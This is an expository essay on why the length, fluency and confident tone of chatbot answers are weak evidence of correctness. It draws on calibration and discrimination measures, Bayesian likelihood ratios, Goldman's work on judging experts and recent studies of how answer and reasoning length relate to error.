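# Telling substance from style in AI answers: why length and confidence are poor evidence of correctness

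## What an answer says and how it sounds

Anyone who judges a chatbot's answer encounters its substance and style together. The *substance* of an answer is what it claims, and whether those claims are true, relevant and sufficient for the question. Its *style* is whatever can change while the claims stay the same, such as length, formatting, fluency and tone. The distinction matters because people and automated graders often mistake a long or confident answer for a correct one, and developers use such judgements to rank language models (the programs behind chatbots) and to train new ones.

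A question with one undisputed answer makes the difference easy to see. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure needless length in chatbot answers, and one of their test questions is "What is the capital of Australia?", which is easy to get wrong but has only one right answer. Here are four invented answers to it:

- Short and right: "Canberra."
- Long and right: "The capital of Australia is Canberra. People often guess Sydney, which is the largest city, but the federal parliament has sat in Canberra since 1927."
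- Short and wrong: "Sydney."
- Long and wrong, in a sure tone: "Great question! The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney. It is the country's largest city and the home of the Opera House, and it is without any doubt the seat of the federal government. I hope that helps!"

A reader can separate substance from style by rewriting an answer, keeping every claim, and checking what has changed. The long wrong answer shrinks from 38 words to 20: "Sydney is Australia's capital, its largest city, the home of the Opera House and the seat of its federal government." The greeting, the sign-off and the two assurances are gone, so they were style. Of the four remaining claims, the two true ones (largest city, Opera House) don't settle the question, and the two that would settle it are false.

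Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, express the same idea as a formula. They treat a text as a pair ⟨S, T⟩, where S is substance and T is style, and produce a second version ⟨S, T′⟩ that differs only in style. If J is the score a judge gives, then J(S, T′) − J(S, T) should be close to zero. They also make versions whose scores should change: a "hollow" text that keeps the persuasive style but drops the support, a "flawed" one with weak logic, and an "enriched" one with more information. They need both kinds of test because a judge who gave every text the same score would pass the style test perfectly without distinguishing good substance from bad.

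All of this assumes that two texts can say the same thing in different words. In *The Status of Style*, Goodman (1975) quotes the critic Stephen Ullmann's view that synonymy "lies at the root of the whole problem of style", then rejects it. Goodman argues that some features of style belong to what is said rather than how it is said. The mention of the Opera House is a small example. It makes the answer sound well informed, but it is also a true claim, so the rewrite keeps it. A reader has to go back to the question to see that it doesn't help answer it.

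### Which words are padding

*Padding* means added words that add no claim bearing on the question. "Great question!" is padding, and so is the Opera House.

Several published definitions are similar to this one but don't take the question into account. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) defines a response as verbose if and only if fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) could carry the same meaning. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to measure verbosity. A model deletes as many non-essential words as it can without changing the meaning, and the number of deleted tokens counts towards the score. This method removes greetings and repetition, but it is less certain to remove the mention of the Opera House, because the answer means something slightly different without it.

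Borisov and colleagues instead write down the *minimal sufficient answer* to a question, meaning the shortest reply that is right, easy to understand and enough for an ordinary user's needs, and count the characters beyond it. Here that answer is "Canberra", so nearly all of the long right answer is excess. But I don't think the extra text is padding, because the remark about Sydney prevents the usual mistake and the date gives the reader something to look up.

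Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, sort the words of an answer into six kinds: the minimal answer, helpful additions, explanation, courtesies, repetition and irrelevance. Their example of a helpful addition is telling someone who asked for the capital of France that Paris is also a centre of art and culture. By the definition above that is padding, since nobody asked about culture, though people will draw this line in different places. The paper also lets a minimal answer be right or wrong, so an answer with no padding, such as "Sydney.", can still be false.

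### Where substance and style are hard to separate

Extra words sometimes add substance. "Water boils at 100 °C" is false in Denver, where it boils at about 95 °C, and adding "at sea level" corrects it. A worked step also adds claims, which can be wrong even when the final answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain one physics answer in nine styles, at three lengths and three levels of certainty. The question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. All nine versions contain the correct answer, velocity. The researchers asked for changes in length and tone, but the physics changed too. The short, confident version contains the false claim that velocity, rather than momentum, "is conserved in collisions".

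"Probably" is harder to classify because it affects tone and also makes a claim about likelihood. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, show that its role depends on the question being answered. If someone asks who left the party and the answer is "Jane probably did", then "That's false, only Jack left" is a fair objection. The claim is about Jane leaving, and "probably" only weakens the speaker's commitment to it. If the question is who *probably* left, the same answer is a claim about the odds, and the fair objection is that Jane was unlikely to leave. "Frankly, Jane left the party" also has a tone, but "frankly" doesn't weaken the speaker's commitment.

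Such a word can be vague even as a claim about odds. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* set "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points, for use in American intelligence estimates. Kent had found that colleagues who all approved the phrase "serious possibility" in a 1951 estimate had meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions.

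Researchers who rewrite texts for experiments disagree on whether certainty is part of style or substance. Ji and colleagues count an "overconfident" rewrite as a change of style alone. The rewriting instructions in *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, forbid making statements about earlier work more or less certain. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) treats a change in certainty as a change in meaning, and suggests checking for one by looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. A rock with 1.49% water fits "roughly 1.5 percent" but contradicts "exactly 1.5 percent", so changing "roughly" to "exactly" changes the substance.

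Kaliutau's check settles most cases. "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is definitely the capital" are true in the same circumstances, so they make the same claim about Australia. The word "definitely" changes only how sure the answer sounds, which needs a separate measure.

The rewrite test depends on someone's judgement that the claims haven't changed. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked four researchers to check 282 AI rewrites of scientific claims. The researchers judged 81.8% consistent with the original, but often disagreed about which ones had changed the meaning. When asked for a cautious tone, for instance, the AI changed an exact 46.6% to "approximately 46.6%". The model judges Kaliutau tested also missed a planted change more often when the prose around it had been reworded too.

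### Correct, complete, useful, persuasive

Clarity is a merit in an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true or complete. For example, "Sydney" is a clear but wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares AI answers with accepted answers to questions about the languages engineers use to describe computer hardware. The AI answers were more readable for 58.3% of the questions, but 49.0% of all the AI answers did not fully cover the accepted answer.

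An answer is *correct* if its claims are true and *complete* if it covers what the question asks for. Both short answers address the whole question, and one of them is correct. *Usefulness* depends on who is asking. A quiz contestant wants only "Canberra", while a pupil who has written "Sydney" gets more from the long correct answer. *Persuasiveness* is how readily a reader accepts the answer, and it is the only one of these merits that the long wrong answer might have.

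Three kinds of evaluator appear throughout the research. A *reader* wants to use the answer and often asked because they didn't already know it. A *paid rater* judges answers for a developer or a researcher, usually under written guidelines. A *model judge* is an AI model prompted to do the same work. Each may score one answer or choose the better of two.

Grading instructions can reward style even when the judge follows them correctly. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a prompt in which the judge gives a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A judge who follows it faithfully will give some credit for detail whether or not the detail is true. In other prompts, the judge scores each quality separately.

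A judge who must pick the better of two wrong answers, such as "Sydney." and the longer version of it, has little except style to go on. If both answers are right, preferring one may be sensible, but the preference is not a judgment of correctness. Gu and colleagues describe formats that allow a tie, and one that separates "both good" from "both bad". LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), about the public ranking Chatbot Arena, accepts that human preference depends partly on "how you say it" and tries to estimate that part separately.

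### Two kinds of confidence, and two ways to measure them

*Expressed confidence* is the certainty an answer conveys, in words ("definitely", "I'm not certain") or as a percentage. *Internal confidence* is an estimate of the model's own certainty, which readers normally don't see. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes several ways to make this estimate. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might produce next, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. On an open question, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability the model assigns to "true". The researcher can also ask the same question repeatedly. If a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers "Canberra" eight times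 and "Sydney" twice, that suggests a confidence of 0.8 in Canberra. None of these methods checks whether the answer is correct, and a model that has learned the common mistake may answer "Sydney" all ten times.

Either kind of confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers a model gives at 75%, three quarters should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

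ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |average confidence − accuracy|

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures it as the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions, and each gets six right and four wrong.

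| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 95% | 85% | 37 points | 1 |

Model A says 90% every time and is right 60% of the time, so it is off by 30 points. For the AUC, pair each right answer with each wrong one. That makes 24 pairs, all of them ties, and 24 halves out of 24 is 0.5. (The formula that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues print gives ties no credit, which would make it 0. Their stated floor of 0.5 for chance needs the half.)

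Model B is perfectly calibrated but no more help in finding the four errors. Model C has the worst calibration of the three, with gaps of 5 points on six answers and 85 points on four, yet anyone who knew how it scored right and wrong answers could discard every answer below 90% confidence and keep only correct ones. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their absolute level, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

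A hedge can be as uninformative as a confident claim. *Probability* (Toulmin, 2012) opens with Eleanor Farjeon's memory of a brother so afraid of saying something false that he added "perhaps" to everything, even the statement that he was Harry. Because he added it to every statement, his "perhaps" can't help separate true statements from false ones. Its AUC is 0.5, the same as that of Model A's 90%.

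Both measures require a set of answers that someone has checked for correctness. A person who reads that Australia's capital is "definitely Sydney" has only one answer, so they can't tell how often this model is right when its answer includes "definitely".

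## Deciding whether a feature counts as evidence

Someone who has a set of checked answers can find out what "definitely" is worth. They count how often the word appears on right answers and how often on wrong ones. Bayes' theorem, in the form that uses odds, turns the two counts into a change of belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds that an answer is right before the reader considers the feature. If a model gets 70% of such questions right, the prior odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The *likelihood ratio* is the share of right answers that have the feature divided by the share of wrong answers that have it. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the *posterior odds*, which are the odds that the answer is right once the reader has considered the feature. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the feature is not evidence. The probability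 that the answer is right is the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It sounds sure on 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, and it hedges the rest. Someone also looks up the answers, and this check passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| What the reader learns | Right answers | Wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right |
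|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 700 | 300 | | 70% |
| It sounds sure | 665 | 255 | 1.12 | 72% |
| It hedges | 35 | 45 | 0.33 | 44% |
| It passes the check | 665 | 30 | 9.5 | 96% |
| It fails the check | 35 | 270 | 0.06 | 11% |

If an answer sounds sure, the odds that it is correct are 2.33 × (95 ÷ 85), or about 2.61, which is a probability of 72%, up two percentage points from 70%. A hedge lowers the probability by 26 points, so it can be informative even when a confident tone is not.

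This chatbot sounds sure in 920 of its 1,000 answers, and a sign that common can't raise the estimated chance that an answer is right by much. Even if all 700 right answers were among the 920, the chance would rise only from 70% to 76%. If a chatbot hedged nearly everything, a rare flat statement might be useful evidence that the answer was right.

Hedges are also rare, which limits their use. Of the 300 wrong answers, 255 have no hedge, so a reader who relies on hedges alone will miss 85% of the errors. Over the whole set, the AUC is 0.55 for tone, barely better than guessing, and 0.925 for the check.

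The same ratio leads to different conclusions depending on how often the chatbot is right to begin with. On harder questions, where it is right only 30% of the time, passing the check would raise the chance that an answer is correct to 80%, and a confident tone would raise it to 32%. The ratios may change too, since each one describes a particular model on a particular kind of question.

### Why length and assurance used to carry more information

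Length can be evidence of a human author's knowledge if a long answer takes an ignorant author more time than an informed one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three pages on land drainage take an engineer an hour and take anyone else a full day in a library. If the reward for writing them is worth half a day's work, only the engineer will bother, so three pages are good evidence that the author is an engineer. If everyone then gets a program that writes three pages in a minute, everyone sends three pages, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. Length was informative because the engineer needed less time than the others. Requiring every author to spend an extra hour would not restore that difference, because it would deter the engineer as much as the others.

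Confident wording works differently, because "definitely" has always been quick to write and any penalty for misusing it came later. A surveyor who was certain about a boundary and turned out to be wrong could lose clients, and so had a reason to save the word for boundaries they had measured. This depends on clients finding out, remembering and being able to go elsewhere. A chatbot has no clients to lose. Its developer does, but that doesn't make the chatbot's wording in a particular answer more careful unless training has penalised confident errors.

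*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of the impressions people form of those who write to them, takes three qualities that make a signal seem costly from Chaudhry and Wald: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and it requires some sacrifice. A handwritten apology has more of all three than a text message. Generative AI may weaken all three in written text, and readers have no reliable way to tell how much of a message an AI wrote. Yet people still form overly positive impressions of others from their messages, even though these tools are widely used.

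Employers do seem to have adjusted. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications, where a carefully customised letter used to indicate a good worker. Before language models, employers were willing to pay much more for workers who sent customised applications, but afterwards they were not. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, than in the market before language models. These hiring figures depend on their model of the market and on the extreme assumption that applications reveal nothing, so the change in what employers would pay is firmer evidence. That change concerns applicants' ability rather than the truth of what they wrote, but the mechanism is the same as in the drainage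 example.

A feature can also become poor evidence when people are selected for having it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two specialists who disagree, and cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer on the use of demeanour. Brewer points out that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay well for it, as they did in the days of the sophists and still do in courts where each side hires its own experts.

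Selection of this kind can even make polish evidence of ignorance. Suppose a law firm has 100 possible witnesses, of whom 25 are informed and polished, 25 are only informed, 25 are only polished, and 25 are neither. Polish isn't evidence yet, since half of the polished witnesses are informed and so are half of the unpolished ones. The firm then hires everyone who has at least one of the two qualities. All 25 of the unpolished witnesses it hires are informed, but only 25 of the 50 polished ones are. A juror who knew how the firm hired should trust the polished witnesses less than the unpolished ones.

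Developers do something similar when they train chatbots on the answers people prefer, because people may prefer an answer because it is right or because it sounds good. Measurement is needed to tell whether this training has pushed the likelihood ratio for length or confidence below 1 in a given chatbot.

### What a layperson can infer from how an expert argues

Goldman describes two ways a layperson can use an expert's argument. One is *direct* justification, where the layperson establishes that the premises are true and support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion for that reason. Laypeople often can't do this because many premises are *esoteric*, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true.

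In *indirect* justification, the layperson judges how the experts perform and infers who knows more. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, and the other offers none in return. The layperson can't assess the rebuttals, but Goldman thinks this pattern is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign of greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign. They may show that an expert has met the objections before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

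Even the stronger of these signs is less useful with a chatbot. A person who doesn't know a subject soon runs out of things that look like rebuttals, which is why an unanswered objection is informative. A chatbot can produce a plausible reply to almost any objection, even when the objection is correct. If a chatbot says Sydney is Australia's capital and someone objects that the capital is Canberra, a reply about Sydney's size and fame looks like a rebuttal, and a reader who knows nothing about Australia can't see that it fails.

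Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence: agreement among experts, appraisals of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. None of these depends on how well an expert speaks. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference gives a layperson a reason to ask who funded a report, though it doesn't show which reports were right.

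Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. A layperson who can't judge today's answer seemingly shouldn't be able to judge yesterday's either, but Goldman replies that anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can judge now. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something others don't, and a layperson can recognise that without having the knowledge themselves. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work, particularly when there were so many possible repairs that luck is an unlikely explanation.

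Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the court to look up an expert witness's record. A chatbot's record is easier to check, because a researcher can ask the model thousands of questions with known answers and record the wording of every reply. The researcher can then work out how often the model is right, and calculate the likelihood ratio for a word like "definitely" from the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that contain it.

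### When a check makes style irrelevant

Once a reader has looked up Australia's capital in a reliable source, the result *screens off* the tone of the chatbot's answer, meaning that the tone adds no further evidence about whether the answer is correct.

Goldman's discussion of agreement among experts shows how this works. Let X be the fact that one expert believes a claim, and Y the fact that a second expert believes it too. The likelihood ratio for both facts together is a product:

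ratio for X and Y = [P(X if true) ÷ P(X if false)] × [P(Y if X and true) ÷ P(Y if X and false)]

If the second expert blindly follows the first, the last bracket is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if the second expert echoes the first only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second chatbot may be close to this if it learned the same mistakes from the same texts.

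The same reasoning applies if we replace the second expert with tone. Let X be the result of checking an answer and Y a confident tone. The check screens off the tone if, among answers with the same result, right and wrong ones are equally likely to sound confident. The formula also shows why a reader can't simply multiply the separate ratios for length and tone. If the confident answers are mostly the long ones, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice.

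A check fully screens off a feature only if it catches every error. The invented check from earlier passes 665 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Suppose the chatbot hedges on 5% of these right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. That makes about 33 hedged right answers and 4 or 5 hedged wrong ones, so a hedged answer has an 88% chance of being right, compared with 96% for all answers that pass. The reader should therefore still pay attention to hedging. If the check had caught every error, all the remaining answers would be right, whether hedged or not.

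Even an imperfect check can sometimes make a feature of style useless as further evidence, if it covers the errors that the feature tracks. For example, if a chatbot hedges only when it is unsure of a date, and the reader has confirmed all the dates, the reader learns nothing more from the hedge, even though other errors may remain.

Few checks cover everything in a long answer. A reader who confirms that Canberra is Australia's capital has not confirmed that parliament has sat there since 1927. Confirming every sentence also doesn't show that the answer is complete. A patient could verify each line of an answer about a medicine and still not learn that it omits a dangerous interaction with another drug. Length may still be informative here, since a one-line reply to a broad medical question has probably left something out.

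In principle, someone who can verify every premise and step of an argument doesn't need to know who wrote it. But Goldman observes that laypeople are usually unaware of most of the counterarguments to an expert's case. An author's record is therefore still useful to them, because it helps them judge whether the author would have known of those counterarguments.

### Answers produced without regard for truth

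A confident tone suggests that the speaker has taken some care over the truth. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes speech without that care. In one example, Fania Pascal was unwell and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. He objected in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt reads this as a complaint that Pascal wasn't even trying to get it right, rather than that she had lied or made a mistake. He considers this indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit.

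Liars have to keep track of the truth because they want to lead people away from it, whereas bullshitters attend to the facts only as much as they need to get away with what they say. What they say may still happen to be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and is still objectionable because of how it was made. People also tend to forgive bullshit more readily than lies, so bullshitters face milder consequences when caught. The risk of such consequences is one of the reasons assurance used to be informative.

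In terms of likelihood ratios, a consistent liar is a useful source, because a listener who knows about the lying can believe the opposite. A speaker whose statements have no connection with the facts is useless. But the statements of a speaker who doesn't care about the truth can still be connected with the facts. A pupil who copies the best student in the class, without caring whether the answers are right, will hand in mostly right answers.

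That distinction matters for the debate about chatbots, which Wyatt reviews in a set of lecture slides, *Output first*. Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that "bullshit" is a better word for a chatbot's false statements than the usual "hallucinations". They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" bullshit if not. On their view, chatbots produce at least soft bullshit, and perhaps hard bullshit if it makes sense to credit them with intentions. Wyatt points out that the label applies to everything a chatbot produces, including its correct and useful answers.

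Gunkel and Coghlan replied in 2025 that the label should depend on the quality of the output. Wyatt sets out three of their reasons. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a chatbot to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, since the human could have cared about the truth and it is doubtful that the chatbot could. Third, a useful label should apply to some outputs and not others. Wyatt's own examples are a list of five philosophy articles from ChatGPT, none of which existed, and a report from another chatbot, Claude, that found real flaws in a draft paper. Wyatt doesn't find these reasons decisive, and accepts that a more sophisticated account of how chatbots produce their answers might overcome the first and third.

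Wyatt builds on Florian Cova's definition of bullshit, which is close to the distinction between style and substance. For Cova, a statement is bullshit if it seems at first to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked closer would find it much less interesting. In his example, a diner in Nice orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. An experienced customer could guess the dish from the name, but the name makes it sound more impressive than it is.

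In Wyatt's simpler version, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. That seems too broad, because it would cover a careful expert's honest mistake. Cova's version works better for chatbot answers because it requires a gap between how a statement first appears and what it turns out to contribute.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that earlier replies to Hicks and colleagues, including Gunkel and Coghlan's, engage with them on their own terms only partly or not at all. Routledge argues that Hicks and colleagues' view has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and proposes understanding language models through philosophical accounts of what artefacts are for. The paper also presents evidence that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it conflicts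 with current advice on good teaching.

A reader can decide whether to believe an answer without settling this dispute. If Hicks and colleagues are right, a chatbot's confident tone is not evidence that it cares about being right. The tone could still be evidence that the answer is correct, as the copying pupil's work is, but only counting right and wrong answers can show whether it is.

### The thesis to be tested

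The thesis is that length, formatting, fluency and an assured tone are weak evidence of correctness, and that the strength and direction of this evidence depend on context, including the model, the kind of question and what the reader has already checked. Style can still be informative. The hedge in the invented example has a likelihood ratio of one third, but real hedges may be stronger or weaker evidence.

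Measurements would show the thesis to be wrong if they found that long or confident answers were right far more often than others across many models and kinds of question, because length and confidence would then not be weak evidence. The thesis would also be wrong if the likelihood ratios for length and confidence stayed about the same across models and kinds of question. The strength of the evidence would then not depend on context, and readers could apply a single rule everywhere.

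## What length tells you about correctness

A chatbot's output has three lengths that are easy to confuse: the length of the answer the reader sees, the length of the model's reasoning, and the amount of padding. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens, and the reader may see little or none of it. A model could reason for several pages and then print only "Canberra." A long answer may also contain no padding.

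Padding doesn't change whether an answer is right, but it can be evidence of error if a model pads more when it is wrong. It can also distort the automatic grading that researchers use to measure correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE, a grader that scores an answer by its overlap with the wording of a reference answer. ROUGE consistently failed answers of more than 100 tokens, whether or not they were true. When the researchers repeated sentences in a model's answers, which leaves the facts unchanged, a method for detecting errors appeared to improve. On one set of questions, its AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repeats. A study of length and correctness therefore needs a grader whose scores aren't affected by length.

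### The length of the visible answer

On short factual questions, wrong answers tend to be longer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered three sets of factual questions under instructions to be concise, and a model judge decided which answers were correct. The AUC for length was between 0.64 and 0.73, which means that in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one was longer about two times in three. Some of this may come from refusals, which the researchers counted as wrong. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer that" is longer than most right answers to a trivia question, but a reader can recognise it without considering its length.

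A longer text, such as a biography, usually mixes true and false claims. Its *factual precision* is the share of those claims that are true. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how precision changes when only the requested length changes. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Their software split each answer into single claims, looked for each one in Wikipedia and, if that failed, searched Google.

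Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500, so the number of false claims per hundred rose from 5.5 to 9.5. In the descriptions, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The software disagreed with human checkers on about one fact in nine, which is more than the drop itself. If the software makes mistakes equally often on short and long biographies, the trend is still real. But longer biographies probably contain more obscure facts, and a search is more likely to miss the evidence for those, so the true drop may be smaller.

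Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. One is that an early error leads to later ones. They put an error into the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate after the altered opening and 90.8% after the original. In ordinary biographies, a false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false, but not later ones.

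GPT-4o did not seem to do worse simply because it had already written a lot. In a test, it wrote 100 to 500 words on a person's early or personal life, then 200 words on the person's career. The career section stayed between 92% and 93% accurate however long the first part was.

They favour an explanation called "facts exhaustion", in which the model gives its most reliable facts first and then has to use less certain ones. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life, its precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points lower than when it divided the 400 words between two parts. The 200-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, wrongly gives 2009 as the year he was appointed Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh, while the 100-word version says his term began in February 2010.

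These experiments can't directly measure how much information GPT-4o has about a subject, but facts exhaustion fits the results better than the other two causes. If facts exhaustion is the cause, the risk of error depends on how much information the model has about the subject as well as on length, so a 500-word answer about a famous actor could be safer than a 100-word answer about an obscure one.

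### One error or many true claims

Readers also have to decide what it means for an answer with many claims to be correct. Suppose a short biography makes 10 claims and a long one makes 50, with the precision that Zhao and colleagues measured at 100 words (94.5%) and 500 words (90.5%). If errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 0.945¹⁰, or about 57%, for the short biography and 0.905⁵⁰, or about 0.7%, for the long one.

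| | 10 claims at 94.5% | 50 claims at 90.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true claims | 9.45 | 45.25 |
| Expected false claims | 0.55 | 4.75 |
| Chance that all are true | 57% | 0.7% |

The long biography almost certainly contains an error, but it also contains about 36 more true claims than the short one. The chance that every claim is true falls from 57% mostly because there are more claims, not because precision is lower. Even at 94.5% precision, 50 claims would all be true only 6% of the time. The short biography is better for someone who will print the text unchecked, while the long one is more useful to someone who wants leads and will check each of them.

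Real errors are unlikely to be independent. GPT-4o presumably makes more errors about obscure people, so some long biographies would be flawless and others full of mistakes.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) makes a similar comparison for chatbots that answer from supplied documents. The researchers generated answers to 50 questions with a concise, a neutral and a detailed prompt, and scored how well the documents supported the claims. The neutral prompt did best and the detailed one worst, 0.179 below the concise one on a scale from 0 to 1. After a statistical correction for answer length, the detailed prompt scored 0.110 higher than the concise one. The researchers conclude that concise answers had seemed better only because they made fewer claims. But the prompts differed only in the length they asked for, so correcting for length removes much of the difference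 the experiment was designed to create. For someone choosing between the prompts, the uncorrected scores are the better guide.

### The length of the reasoning

The strongest figures for length come from mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran eight openly available models on 1,171 problems from five tests, with eight attempts at each problem. Length here means the length of the whole output, including any reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems with no answer options, length predicted correctness with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the model, and shorter outputs were more likely to be right. The grader compared only final answers, so an output's length did not itself affect its grade.

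That is strong evidence against long outputs. Even so, a long output may well be right if the model rarely fails. One of the models, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, solved 96% of MATH-500 and had an AUC of 0.87. Suppose a cutoff for "too long" catches 80% of its wrong attempts and 20% of its right ones, which is roughly what that AUC allows. Out of 1,000 attempts, the cutoff would flag about 34 wrong ones and 191 right ones, so 85% of the flagged attempts would be correct.

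*U-Space* (2026) describes a similar limit. On four tests, the median length of wrong reasoning was between 1.33 and 4.79 times that of right reasoning, but the two groups overlapped too much to tell from length whether a particular answer was right.

Length was also less informative on tests other than MATH-500. In Althoubi's study, the AUC for all eight models was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four tests combined. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on individual tests of open-ended mathematics, but from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice tests.

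Training doesn't seem to explain the difference. Devic and colleagues reported that length becomes a useful signal after a model is trained to reason, and Althoubi predicted in writing that the reasoning models would show a stronger link, but they didn't. On MATH-500, the average AUC was 0.872 for models that reasoned first and 0.878 for the others, and Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest AUC. Althoubi's explanation is that length has to vary a lot to be informative, and it varies little on multiple-choice questions.

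Lucky guesses are another limit on multiple-choice tests. Gemma-3-12B chose the right option on 38.6% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options. If it either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knows a share K of the answers:

K = (0.386 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.18

On that assumption, 53% of its right answers are lucky guesses. Nothing in the output, including its length, can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those comparisons are correct half the time on average. The best possible AUC is therefore 0.47 + 0.53 ÷ 2, or about 0.735.

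One of the higher ranges also needs some caution, because Althoubi stopped each output at 32,768 tokens, and an output that reaches the limit without an answer is both very long and wrong. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, outputs without an answer made up 28% of Qwen3-8B's errors with reasoning on. On MATH-500, models rarely reached the limit.

### Why difficulty links length to error

Length can separate right from wrong attempts even if it makes no difference on any particular problem. Suppose a model always writes 2,000 tokens on an easy problem and 10,000 on a hard one, with these invented results:

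| | Length of each attempt | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 2,000 tokens | 95 | 5 |
| 100 hard problems | 10,000 tokens | 40 | 60 |

Right and wrong attempts at the hard problems are equally long, and so are those at the easy ones. Yet the AUC for length over the whole set is 0.81, because most of the wrong attempts were at hard problems. If someone already knows that a problem is hard, the length of an attempt tells them nothing more about whether it is right. On a test with only hard problems, the AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

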